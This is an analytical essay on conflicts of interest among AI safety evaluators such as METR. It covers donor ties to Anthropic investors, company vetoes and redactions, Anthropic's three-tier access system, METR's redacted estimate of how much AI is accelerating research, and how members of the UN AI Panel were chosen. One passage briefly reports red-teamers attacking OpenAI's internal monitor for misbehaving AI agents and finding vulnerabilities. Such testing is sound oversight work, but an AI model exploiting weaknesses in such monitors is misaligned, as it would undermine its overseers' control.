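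Donations can also fall sharply. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article from 2026, reports that the annual revenue of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024 and drew on its reserves to keep operating. The fall may look worse than it was, since a large grant can appear in one year's accounts and pay for several years' work. But an organisation with so few large donors has to worry about each donor's decisions, much as a commercial evaluator worries about its main client.

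METR's success in raising $71 million is limited evidence that other evaluators could do without company fees. METR is the best-known evaluator, and it raised the money in a year when failures of AI systems were in the news. Smaller organisations would have to approach many of the same donors. Private investment is another option. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026, according to CNBC. But investors expect a return, so a company like Vals eventually needs paying customers.

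With more money, METR can at least decline funding that others accept. Anthropic pays directly for the work of the Accenture evaluators embedded in the company. On its blog, it justified this by the urgency of the work and said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. METR and other nonprofits have been discussing doing similar work inside Anthropic at their own expense.

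### Free models, shared staff and future jobs

A rule against payment does not stop companies from giving evaluators other things of value. AI companies usually charge for their models by the token, a unit of text often shorter than a word. METR describes the free tokens it receives as significant and uses them for evaluations, research and engineering, but its account of its funding does not state their value. Barnes listed free access as another of METR's conflicting incentives and wrote that several companies provided it even when METR was not conducting a particular evaluation.

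With $71 million in commitments, METR could probably pay for much of its use of models that are on sale. A company could make that work more expensive by ending free access, but it could not stop it. But METR can get unreleased models only from their developers.

Some people at the evaluators also used to work for the companies. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) reports that Tom Cunningham, a senior economist and most recently a data scientist at OpenAI, has joined its staff. Page Hedley, who co-founded and runs the evaluator Guidelight, was once OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. He later directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a charity that advises donors and helps fund METR. Rajiv Dattani, METR's former chief operating officer, sits on its board and was a founding adviser to Transluce.

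Such people can be worth hiring because someone who has trained a frontier model knows where its safety tests are weak and which of a company's reassurances to doubt. But a former employee may arrive with shares she cannot yet sell, which Koivula and Tlaie consider particularly likely in AI because of how companies restrict sales. Recusal deals with the shares if the evaluator has enough other staff to do the work, but not with friendships or with assumptions about AI that former colleagues have in common and may never question.

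The prospect of a future job is harder to regulate because it can influence a researcher even if nobody offers or promises anything. A researcher at a nonprofit knows that the company she is assessing could pay her several times her salary, and a report that embarrasses its managers might end her chances of a job there. But AI companies also hire people to find faults in their models, so a sharp and well-founded criticism may improve her chances. Transluce's recusal rule covers people who work for a developer or have a significant financial interest in one, but it does not mention job offers or require a waiting period before an evaluator joins a company she has assessed.

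### From an Anthropic investor to METR

METR's ban on donations covers employees of AI companies but not investors in them. One such link between Anthropic and METR is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped found Skype. In May 2021 he led Anthropic's first major funding round, which raised $124 million. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, he also attends Anthropic's board meetings as an observer.

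Tallinn donates through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to organisations working on AI risk and related subjects. METR lists the fund's recommendations as a source of support. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* reproduces the record of a grant from the fund's 2025 round. The record lists Tallinn as the donor, METR as the recipient charity, and the amount as $120,000 plus $428,000 in matching funds. Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, thus gave about $548,000 to an organisation that assesses Anthropic.

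The gift equals about 4 per cent of METR's contributions in 2024 and less than 1 per cent of the commitments it announced in 2026, so METR could afford to lose it. Nothing in the record links the gift to profits from Anthropic, and Tallinn was wealthy before the company existed. But if he has kept his stake, one of METR's donors stands to lose money when METR publishes something that damages Anthropic.

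Schmidt Sciences, which supports METR, has a connection like Tallinn's. It is a philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, who ran Google for a decade and made his fortune from its shares. Google is also among the companies METR assesses.

The largest private funder of AI safety work has ties to Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, distributes Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's money and, by the newsletter's estimate, provides 30 to 40 per cent of all tracked AI safety funding. Holden Karnofsky, one of its founders, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. Open Philanthropy gave about $1.5 million to METR's predecessor in 2022, but METR's current list of supporters does not include it.

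The newsletter found no evidence that Karnofsky's position had influenced any grant. Its claim that no mechanism exists to prevent such influence goes too far. Coefficient Giving has conflict-of-interest rules that, among other things, forbid its staff to trade in companies on a restricted list or to trade on confidential information. These rules cover the people who recommend grants, but not the investments of the donors whose money those people distribute.

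Anthropic's planned stock market listing could greatly increase the money available from people with ties to the company. On 1 June 2026, Anthropic filed confidentially for a listing, according to the newsletter. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so much of the wealth of Anthropic's staff and early investors has existed only on paper. After a listing, they can usually sell within months, and many intend to give a lot away.

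Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to donate 80 per cent of their wealth, though the pledge does not specify recipients. The newsletter estimates that the donations could come to $37.8 billion. That estimate may be unreliable, because it rests on reported ownership stakes and the newsletter describes the sum as about seven times $336 million, when it is more than a hundred times as large. But even 1 per cent of $37.8 billion would be over five times the commitments that METR raised in 2026.

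METR's rule would exclude gifts from the founders while they work at Anthropic. As worded, it would still allow gifts from an early investor, or from an engineer who had resigned the month before. METR also accepts grants from pooled funds run by Longview and by Effektiv Spenden, a German charity. Donors to these funds let the managers decide where the money goes, so an Anthropic employee's contribution could reach METR without her having directed it there.

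A listing would also make some conflicts easier to remove. An evaluator who used to work at Anthropic could sell her shares at a public price, while now she may have no way to sell them. But a critical report could move the share price within minutes, so evaluators and their funders would need firm rules against trading on findings before publication. Donors could also give shares instead of cash. METR's *Why donate?* invites gifts of stock through the platform Every.org, which passes donations on in batches, so METR would probably receive cash rather than become a shareholder.

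### The charge that independence is manufactured

The most direct attack on these arrangements was *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (28 November 2026) by Joe Bak-Coleman, who had led the study of undisclosed industry ties in social media research. It responded to an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve organisations, which said that AI companies should rely on embedded evaluators who are "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman asked whether the forum's own members met that description.

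Bak-Coleman described a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities help create evaluators, and staff move among all three. Much of the money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given sum and has long treated AI as a threat to human survival. He mapped these connections, with Hedley's career as one of his main examples, and asked readers how they would react if oil companies and environmental inspectors were connected in the same way.

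Bak-Coleman applied one of METR's own standards. METR asks its staff to write down any conflicts of interest among the people working on a risk assessment and consider whether publishing them would leave a reasonable outsider with "materially less trust in the assessment". He thought the funding and staffing of the field as a whole would fail this test.

Bak-Coleman expected evaluators to reply that some of the billionaires had transferred their stakes to charitable vehicles, and that former employees of AI companies had sold their shares or changed their minds. Both replies have some merit. A donor who has irrevocably given his shares to a foundation no longer gets richer when the price rises, but the foundation does, and it then has more to give to evaluators. Selling shares ends a former employee's financial interest but doesn't change her friendships or her view of the company. Bak-Coleman's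 own answer was that he objected to the structure and how it looks to the public, whatever the intentions of the people in it.

According to their published policies, the evaluators have also done a good deal to manage these ties. METR refuses employees' money, Transluce publishes what it accepts, and both Transluce and Apollo recuse staff with financial interests. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the letter Bak-Coleman criticised also says embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture would struggle to meet that condition because it is Anthropic's business partner. These measures reduce particular conflicts, but evaluators still depend just as much on a small group of donors who know one another and worry about the same risks.

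Most of the ties appear on the organisations' own websites, so their existence is not in serious dispute. Bak-Coleman calls his map incomplete and says he relied heavily on AI to make it, so individual connections need checking before anyone repeats them. A map of this kind also shows little about the strength of each tie. A grant worth 4 per cent of an evaluator's annual income and employee donations worth 38 per cent both count as connections, but they give the donors very different amounts of leverage.

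Bak-Coleman does not show that any tie changed a finding. He cites no report that an evaluator softened and does not compare the conclusions of evaluators with different funders. SaferAI, a nonprofit that scores AI companies on their safety practices, is a useful test of his argument because its ties are unusually close. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Tallinn is its main funder, and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board and comments on its scoring method. Anthropic consistently comes first in its ratings, which could reflect favouritism. But SaferAI has also lowered Anthropic's score three times, from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, and Anthropic may simply have the best practices of a poor group. Deciding between these explanations would require a rating of the same companies by someone with no such ties.

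It is unclear which way donations would bias evaluators, as with company money. Bak-Coleman's comparison with oil and tobacco implies that evaluators would go easy on the companies. But he also complains that "crank claims" about AI destroying humanity have become respectable, and donors who fear extinction might prefer evaluators who find alarming results.

Some critics of the evaluators do take the risk of extinction seriously. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an online essay by one of them, argues that evaluation began as a flagship project of people worried about AI and ended up helping AI companies. A reader commented that a law to restrain the companies would need someone to enforce it, and would be easier to pass if capable evaluators already existed. The two disagree about whether the mere existence of evaluators helps the companies, but neither claims that donors altered a result.

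Bak-Coleman's argument about appearances is stronger. A reasonable reader who learned that Anthropic employees supplied a third of an evaluator's revenue would probably trust its favourable report on Anthropic less, at least until someone else had repeated the work. The same reader might not be troubled by Tallinn's half-million dollars to METR. METR's test can account for this difference because it covers a particular assessment and the people who worked on it. Applying the test to twelve organisations at once gives the same answer for those that refuse employees' money and those that depend on it.

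### Experts who gave up pay or posts

Some experts have dealt with their own conflicts of interest by leaving their companies. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, resigned from Google in May 2023 after about ten years, giving up a senior post and its salary. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how his words would affect Google, and added that the company had acted very responsibly. He was 75 and also mentioned his age as a reason for leaving, so his departure is weak evidence that Google had been silencing him.

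Daniel Kokotajlo took a larger financial risk when he left OpenAI in 2024. He said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and those who refused stood to lose their vested shares, which they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although by his account the shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. After the terms became public and caused an outcry, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares and released former employees from the agreement, so Kokotajlo did not lose his shares.

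Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reported that he left before the shares promised to him became his to keep. Soon afterwards, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. CNBC reported that the essay followed the departure of researchers who had voiced fears about the technology, but this does not establish that they prompted it.

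Giving up money is good evidence that an expert means what she says, but much weaker evidence that she is right. A person can make a sacrifice for a mistaken belief, and may then find the belief harder to abandon. We can also infer little from these cases about the researchers who stayed. Some may be keeping quiet to protect their shares, while others may have looked at the same systems and been less worried.

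The public also loses something when an expert leaves a company. Kokotajlo could criticise OpenAI freely after 2024, but he could no longer see the models it was training or read its internal safety results. An outside evaluator who wants to know about the newest systems has to ask the company.

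## Company control over access and publication

An evaluator that takes no money from AI companies still needs their permission for most of its work. METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 assessments since March 2023, and METR labels 19 of them partnerships with the companies concerned. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download. The leading American companies keep their best models on their own servers and hold the only records of how they train and use them. They can therefore decide which evaluators get access, what those evaluators see, what they may publish and whether they can return.

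### From selection to renewal

Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own evaluators, which experts see as a threat to independence, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. The polluting plants in Gujarat had the same power when they hired their own auditors. A company doesn't need to ask an evaluator for favours if it can pick one whose methods or opinions already suit it, and the public never learns who else might have done the work. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly named METR as an appropriate evaluator, KSL reported. METR had already been working at Anthropic for a month.

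The contract settles an evaluator's rights before anyone knows what she will find. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could veto the METR review and redact any part of it. A contract also sets the scope of the work, and a narrow scope can keep an awkward question out of a review without anyone refusing to answer it. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated research, it noted that the report relied heavily on evidence the public could not see, including an internal staff survey. But METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to withhold that evidence.

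Once the evaluator starts work, the company controls her access. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, which sets out how dangerous the company thinks its models are, and they called their review relatively lightweight. They could test Anthropic's reasoning but had no independent way to check the facts behind it. An evaluator can complain that a company withheld a document only if she knows the document exists.

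The company then reads the draft. Its staff can correct mistakes and spot secrets, but they can also argue for gentler wording. METR has sometimes shown readers what changed at this stage. In March 2026 it published two reviews of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. One covered the 11 February version and the other a revised version that METR received on 3 March, and an appendix explained how the two reviews differed. Jurkovic and colleagues say they made minor changes to wording and method after hearing from Anthropic but changed none of their conclusions. Readers can't check this, because only the final text is public.

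Redaction removes specified information and leaves the conclusions to the evaluator. It can be harmless. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, Sato, a METR staff member, listed the redactions: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. He said none of them affected METR's conclusions.

METR used a different procedure for its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026. It wrote a private report for each of the four participating companies, which then approved the non-public evidence METR could disclose, according to METR's announcement as reproduced in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. When disclosure requires approval, a company can keep a fact secret by doing nothing, while a company with only a right of redaction has to ask for each cut. METR said it had left out nothing important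 to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

A company with a veto over publication can block an evaluator's report. If the contract also forbids the evaluator from mentioning the veto, nobody outside will know the report existed. Delaying a report is a milder form of the same power, because a warning about a model is much less useful once the model is on sale.

Finally, a company can influence reviewers through its control over their future access and publication rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. That is a reasonable way to build trust with a new partner, but it means SecureBio is reviewing the work of a company that will soon decide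 how much SecureBio may see and publish.

METR's record suggests that an evaluator can criticise a company without losing access. In May 2026 METR judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. It had several objections to the rigour of the argument and thought the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. Three months later Anthropic gave METR far more access than before. But METR is prominent enough that journalists would notice if Anthropic dropped it. A smaller organisation has less protection and may reasonably be more careful about criticising a company.

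### Pledges and terms in autumn 2026

In his essay of 12 September 2026 calling for slower development, Amodei also urged the leading companies to let outside evaluators work inside them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he also supported giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft posted in favour of the idea.

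Six days later came the open letter that Bak-Coleman would criticise, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than a hundred people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The letter set five conditions:

- Evaluators keep full editorial control, disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest, and accept no reward that depends on their findings. The companies do not own or govern them and have no other significant business with them.
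- Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them report where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
- Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only through a time-limited process, to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
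- Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that would survive such a dispute.
- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

Several signatories run organisations that would get more work if companies accepted these terms, so the letter is partly a trade's statement of its own working conditions. That doesn't make the conditions wrong, and most of them answer a lever described above. The fourth deals with renewal, for example, and the fifth with access. Selection is the gap. The letter tells companies what kind of evaluator to choose but leaves the choice to them. (It also recommends AEF-1, the forum's existing standard, as one example of suitable terms.)

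In the week of 12 October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. One person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the same information can be both valuable intellectual property and relevant to a model's risks, which leads to disputes and redactions. Another said that Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks. Both people were anonymous, but the terms that Anthropic imposed on Jurkovic and colleagues show that it had recently held a complete veto.

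METR published its own proposals on 14 October. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced a three-tier system the next day.

| Tier | Access | What the evaluator may publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio |
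| Second | More information | Findings without approval, subject to redactions the evaluator can challenge in public | None named in CNA's report |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Much the same as in the second tier | METR |

Under the third tier, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic said it could not veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question publicly without revealing the redacted content. According to CNA, METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, instead describes these as categories that Anthropic may redact. Readers will not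 see this information in either case, but if it is only redacted, METR can read it and take it into account.

These are much better terms than a veto, but Anthropic still has some editorial control in the first tier, because it decides whether the report is published. A favourable first-tier review is therefore weak evidence, as published antidepressant trials were, because readers can't know how many unfavourable ones went unpublished. SecureBio did publish a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report, so approval is possible. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture. Anthropic said that its partnerships other than the one with METR were at an early stage and carried more limited rights.

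Anthropic compared the arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The two are similar mostly in that outsiders work on site. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, whereas a bank doesn't select its inspectors and can't make them leave, because they work for a public authority with legal powers over it.

OpenAI promised a similar approach, and it has let outsiders test parts of its safety work. METR's *Updates* describes an exercise, published on 22 October, in which one employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for catching misbehaviour by AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done much the same at Anthropic in March. Such tests can produce results that embarrass a company, but each covers one safeguard for a few weeks, which is much less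 than employee-like access to everything relevant to risk.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed example of what a company can show an evaluator but keep from everyone else. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI greatly accelerates the development of its successors, dangerous capabilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and METR published its report on 5 November.

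This assessment did not fall under the new tiers, although METR's employees got their desks at Anthropic during the same period. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said that the assessment had begun well before the embedded-evaluator programme and was separate from it. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, a much broader right than it has under the third tier.

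METR called its access to Anthropic's internal data unprecedented, in a summary quoted by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on algorithmic efficiency and training compute (the processing power used to train models), staff surveys, counts of code written, and internal documents about research that AI had done by itself. It also held about 15 interviews with key staff, on agreed topics that excluded the most sensitive ones. In a small number of cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information altogether.

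Two Anthropic researchers met frequently with METR's staff, collected data, ran analyses and commented on the work. METR believed these two knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring this acceleration. METR could hardly have understood the records without their help, but this meant that employees of the company being assessed prepared some of the evidence.

METR concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate, a range based on their judgement. A narrower calculation used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with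 a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR also estimated that about 80 per cent of the current acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI, though it described this estimate as very uncertain. If Anthropic is now moving at twice its old rate, it would be moving at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted human researchers and rarely made fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that this could soon change. METR found no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the work and it was not confident in this finding.

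On the same day, METR published a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR had read both the public version of the August risk report and a private one, and said the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", KSL reported.

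That is a direct criticism of a company by an evaluator with staff in its offices, and Anthropic let it stand a few weeks before a planned stock market listing. The case is good evidence that a company with the right to redact a report does not automatically get to dictate its conclusions. Anthropic may not have had much to lose from the main estimate, though, since investors may like to hear that a company has doubled its pace, even if its chief executive has been asking the industry to slow down. The remark about the risk report is a better test, because no company benefits from being told that it disclosed too little to the public.

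### What a reader can check

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had submitted a full report of about 100 pages. It could publish its highest-level conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

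METR's claims therefore differ a good deal in how far an outsider can test them.

| Claim | What an outsider can check | What she must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | Scores of models already on sale | Scores of unreleased models |
| Overall improvement is about twice as fast | Whether the estimate fits the published scores | The weight METR gave to redacted evidence |
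| Growth in training compute did not cause this | Very little | Anthropic's compute records |
| AI caused about 80 per cent of it | Very little | Internal data, interviews and METR's judgement |
| No major bottleneck is in sight for the next 12 months | Progress over those months, once it has happened | METR's analysis of bottlenecks, which Anthropic redacted |
| Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration | The wording of the public report | The private version and the internal data |
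| Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence | METR and Anthropic agree that the cuts were extensive | Whether each cut was necessary |

The 1.9 figure looks like the most solid claim, but it also depends on unreleased models. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7 in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's is higher because it included these newer models. Three of them finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with the Mythos model, and had otherwise kept its old pace. If Anthropic releases the newer models, outsiders will be able to test them and check METR's figure, but several months late.

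Some of the evidence that did reach the public is poor. In informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Newspapers repeated the number, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Most of the evidence that persuaded METR has not reached the public.

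Mowshowitz takes the redactions as a hint that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. He may be right, but METR did not claim that the redacted evidence was decisive. It said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine it. According to Infobae, METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

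Cotra (2026), a METR staff member writing in a personal capacity, had warned against this kind of reliance six weeks earlier. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* argued that the field cannot develop safety standards if it has to depend on opaque judgement. She pointed out that methods are not settled and that companies do not make standard claims an auditor could simply confirm or reject, so other researchers need to see the evidence to argue about what it means. On that view, the November report met only part of the need, by providing a trustworthy evaluator with full access.

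### Why Anthropic withheld the evidence

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish gave two reasons for them in his statement: the details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive, and publishing them might show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said the company was still weighing the arguments.

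The safety reason is serious. If a particular technique has doubled a company's rate of progress, anyone who wants AI development to slow down should hesitate before publishing it. But the same redaction protects Anthropic's lead over its rivals, so outsiders can't tell which reason decided a given case. The safety argument is stronger for withholding methods than for withholding measurements, because a rival learns much more from a description of how Anthropic trains its models than from a more exact figure for how fast they are improving. Yet KSL reported that the redactions limited METR's ability to communicate more detailed estimates of the acceleration, which suggests that some of them removed more than descriptions of methods.

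Better contract terms might not have changed the outcome. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter allows redactions that protect critical interests in intellectual property and public safety, and Anthropic could have cited both. Under the third tier, METR could have publicly challenged individual cuts, but without revealing what they contained. Anthropic could have made the same cuts only if the permitted categories were broad enough to cover them.

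Anthropic's veto over Jurkovic and colleagues led to no redactions, while its weaker right over the November report led to the removal of most of the best evidence. Access probably explains the difference, since Jurkovic and colleagues had read one document and METR's second team had spent 11 weeks with the company's most valuable secrets. If so, evaluators with closer access will tend to reach better-informed conclusions but have less evidence they can show.

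Anthropic said it would soon release its own analysis of its rate of progress, but the company would again be choosing the evidence. Another evaluator could read the full report without its being published, under the same duty of secrecy, and say whether it supported METR's conclusions. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the report, and endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that lawmakers subpoena Anthropic. Officials with legal powers would not need the company's permission or have to worry about losing future access, though the public would have to trust the officials.

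## How governments appoint, fund and host expert panels

Experts who work through governments depend less on AI companies but more on the governments themselves. Governments decide what an official panel may study, who sits on it, who pays for it, who runs its office and when it must report. They also decide whether to endorse or ignore the published report. A government can use these powers to shape a report without asking for a change to its wording.

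### The UN AI Panel's mandate

The UN General Assembly created the UN AI Panel in August 2025 through a resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Panel is to produce one report a year that draws together existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and it may add shorter briefs on topics it considers necessary. The report must be relevant to policy without prescribing any, and the Panel may not cover military AI.

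Member states excluded military AI from the UN Panel's remit before any scientist had expressed an opinion on it. It is a large subject, and the one on which governments have the most to hide. Citizen Portal, a website that summarises public meetings, reports that a journalist asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, about the use of AI in places such as Gaza. He called weaponisation a major concern and said the Panel should clarify what technologies exist and how people are using them. If the summary is accurate, he wanted the Panel to examine a subject that member states had excluded.

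The ban on recommendations is easier to defend. When the Panel's co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented their first report in July 2026, reporters pressed them for policy advice. According to an automatic UN transcript, Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. An AFP reporter objected that the IPCC had described climate science for years without recommending anything, and that this had not worked. Bengio answered that scientists could campaign as individuals, as he and Ressa do, while a separate UN meeting of governments discussed policy.

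In practice, evidence and advice were not so clearly separated. Ressa said at the same briefing that the most urgent change in governance was to regulate the systems that persuade and manipulate people instead of policing individual posts, and she presented this as a claim in the report. Guterres, introducing the report, told governments "do not wait". The Panel cannot stop the UN from attaching a political message to its findings, and the states that wrote the mandate can do little to stop Panel members from hinting at one.

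### Forty members from 2,600 applicants

Between 25 September and 31 October 2025, anyone could apply to join the Panel. The UN received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to its *FAQ*. The UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU), its cultural agency UNESCO and its Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the applications, according to the UN's *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. Guterres then recommended forty candidates to the General Assembly.

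Under the resolution, he was to look for outstanding expertise, a mix of disciplines, and regional and gender balance, and to give "due consideration" to governments' nominees. He could choose no more than two people of the same nationality or affiliation, and nobody employed by the UN. The resolution did not bar employees of governments or AI companies.

About one in 65 applicants got a seat on the UN panel. With that many candidates, officials could have assembled dozens of respectable panels with quite different opinions about AI. The UN has explained its criteria but not how the reviewers weighed them. The General Assembly received forty names for forty seats, so governments could reject the list but not choose among alternatives. The Secretary-General and the officials who advised him therefore had most of the power over membership.

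The Assembly had created the Panel by consensus, but in February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on its members. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 member states did not vote.

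The United States called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and competence. Its delegate added that the country would not hand authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained of "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members, the Inquirer reported. The complaint about transparency has some substance, for the reasons above. The complaint about authority is weaker, because the Panel cannot make or enforce rules. The UN publishes the Panel's findings but has no power to approve them. China has two members and Russia has one, while the United States has two, the computer scientists Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer.

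Digital Watch reports that Ukraine supported the Panel but was worried about a possible conflict of interest involving an expert whom Russia had nominated. It does not name the expert, but the only Russian member listed in the UN's *Panel Members* is Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at Sberbank, a state-controlled Russian bank that develops its own AI models. He also chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics.

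The Panel's first report cites two publications about Sberbank's GigaChat models, one written by the models' developers. These citations may mean little, because the report also cites models from many other countries and companies. But readers can't find out whether Neznamov proposed the references or stayed out of the discussion.

The selection rules were a compromise between developing countries, which wanted a limited link to governments, and richer countries, which wanted none. Developing countries won consideration for national nominations, one of the two co-chair posts, and sessions up to twice a year in which the Assembly can give the co-chairs its views. Richer countries kept governments away from the text of the panel's reports and avoided a plenary, the body of member states that sets the rules in the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart.

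Governments wanted to keep the UN's own agencies at a distance too. Oweke writes that UN bodies fight over who is responsible for AI because donors' contributions are shrinking. Some lobby governments to take positions that would strengthen the bodies' own mandates, and some give procedural advice that suits their own interests.

### Members' jobs and other interests

Four members have their main jobs at large American technology companies: Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, who runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya; Joëlle Barral, who leads research at Google DeepMind; Maximilian Nickel, a research director at Meta; and Silvio Savarese, the chief scientist of Salesforce. The UN lists them under Ethiopia, France, Germany and Italy, so the limit on nationality did not restrict the share of members who work for American companies. The limit on affiliation would have allowed two employees from each of twenty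 companies.

Almost every government in the negotiations said it wanted distance from these companies, yet 117 of them voted for the list. One reason may be that the companies know things about frontier AI that few academics do. The four members with company ties cannot outvote the other 36, and those ties differ in strength. Tadesse's laboratory works with charities and governments on social problems. Nickel leads research at Meta on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and on the democratic governance of frontier AI. The Panel has to judge companies like Meta on both subjects. Oweke writes that some of the employers have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff.

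The count of four also depends on the definition. It leaves out Neznamov and Román Orús, who co-founded the Spanish company Multiverse Computing and is its chief scientific officer. Several academics on the Panel have founded AI businesses. Jian Wang, one of the Chinese members, founded Alibaba's cloud computing arm and now directs a research laboratory. Other members have government ties. Yutaka Matsuo, for example, chairs a committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office.

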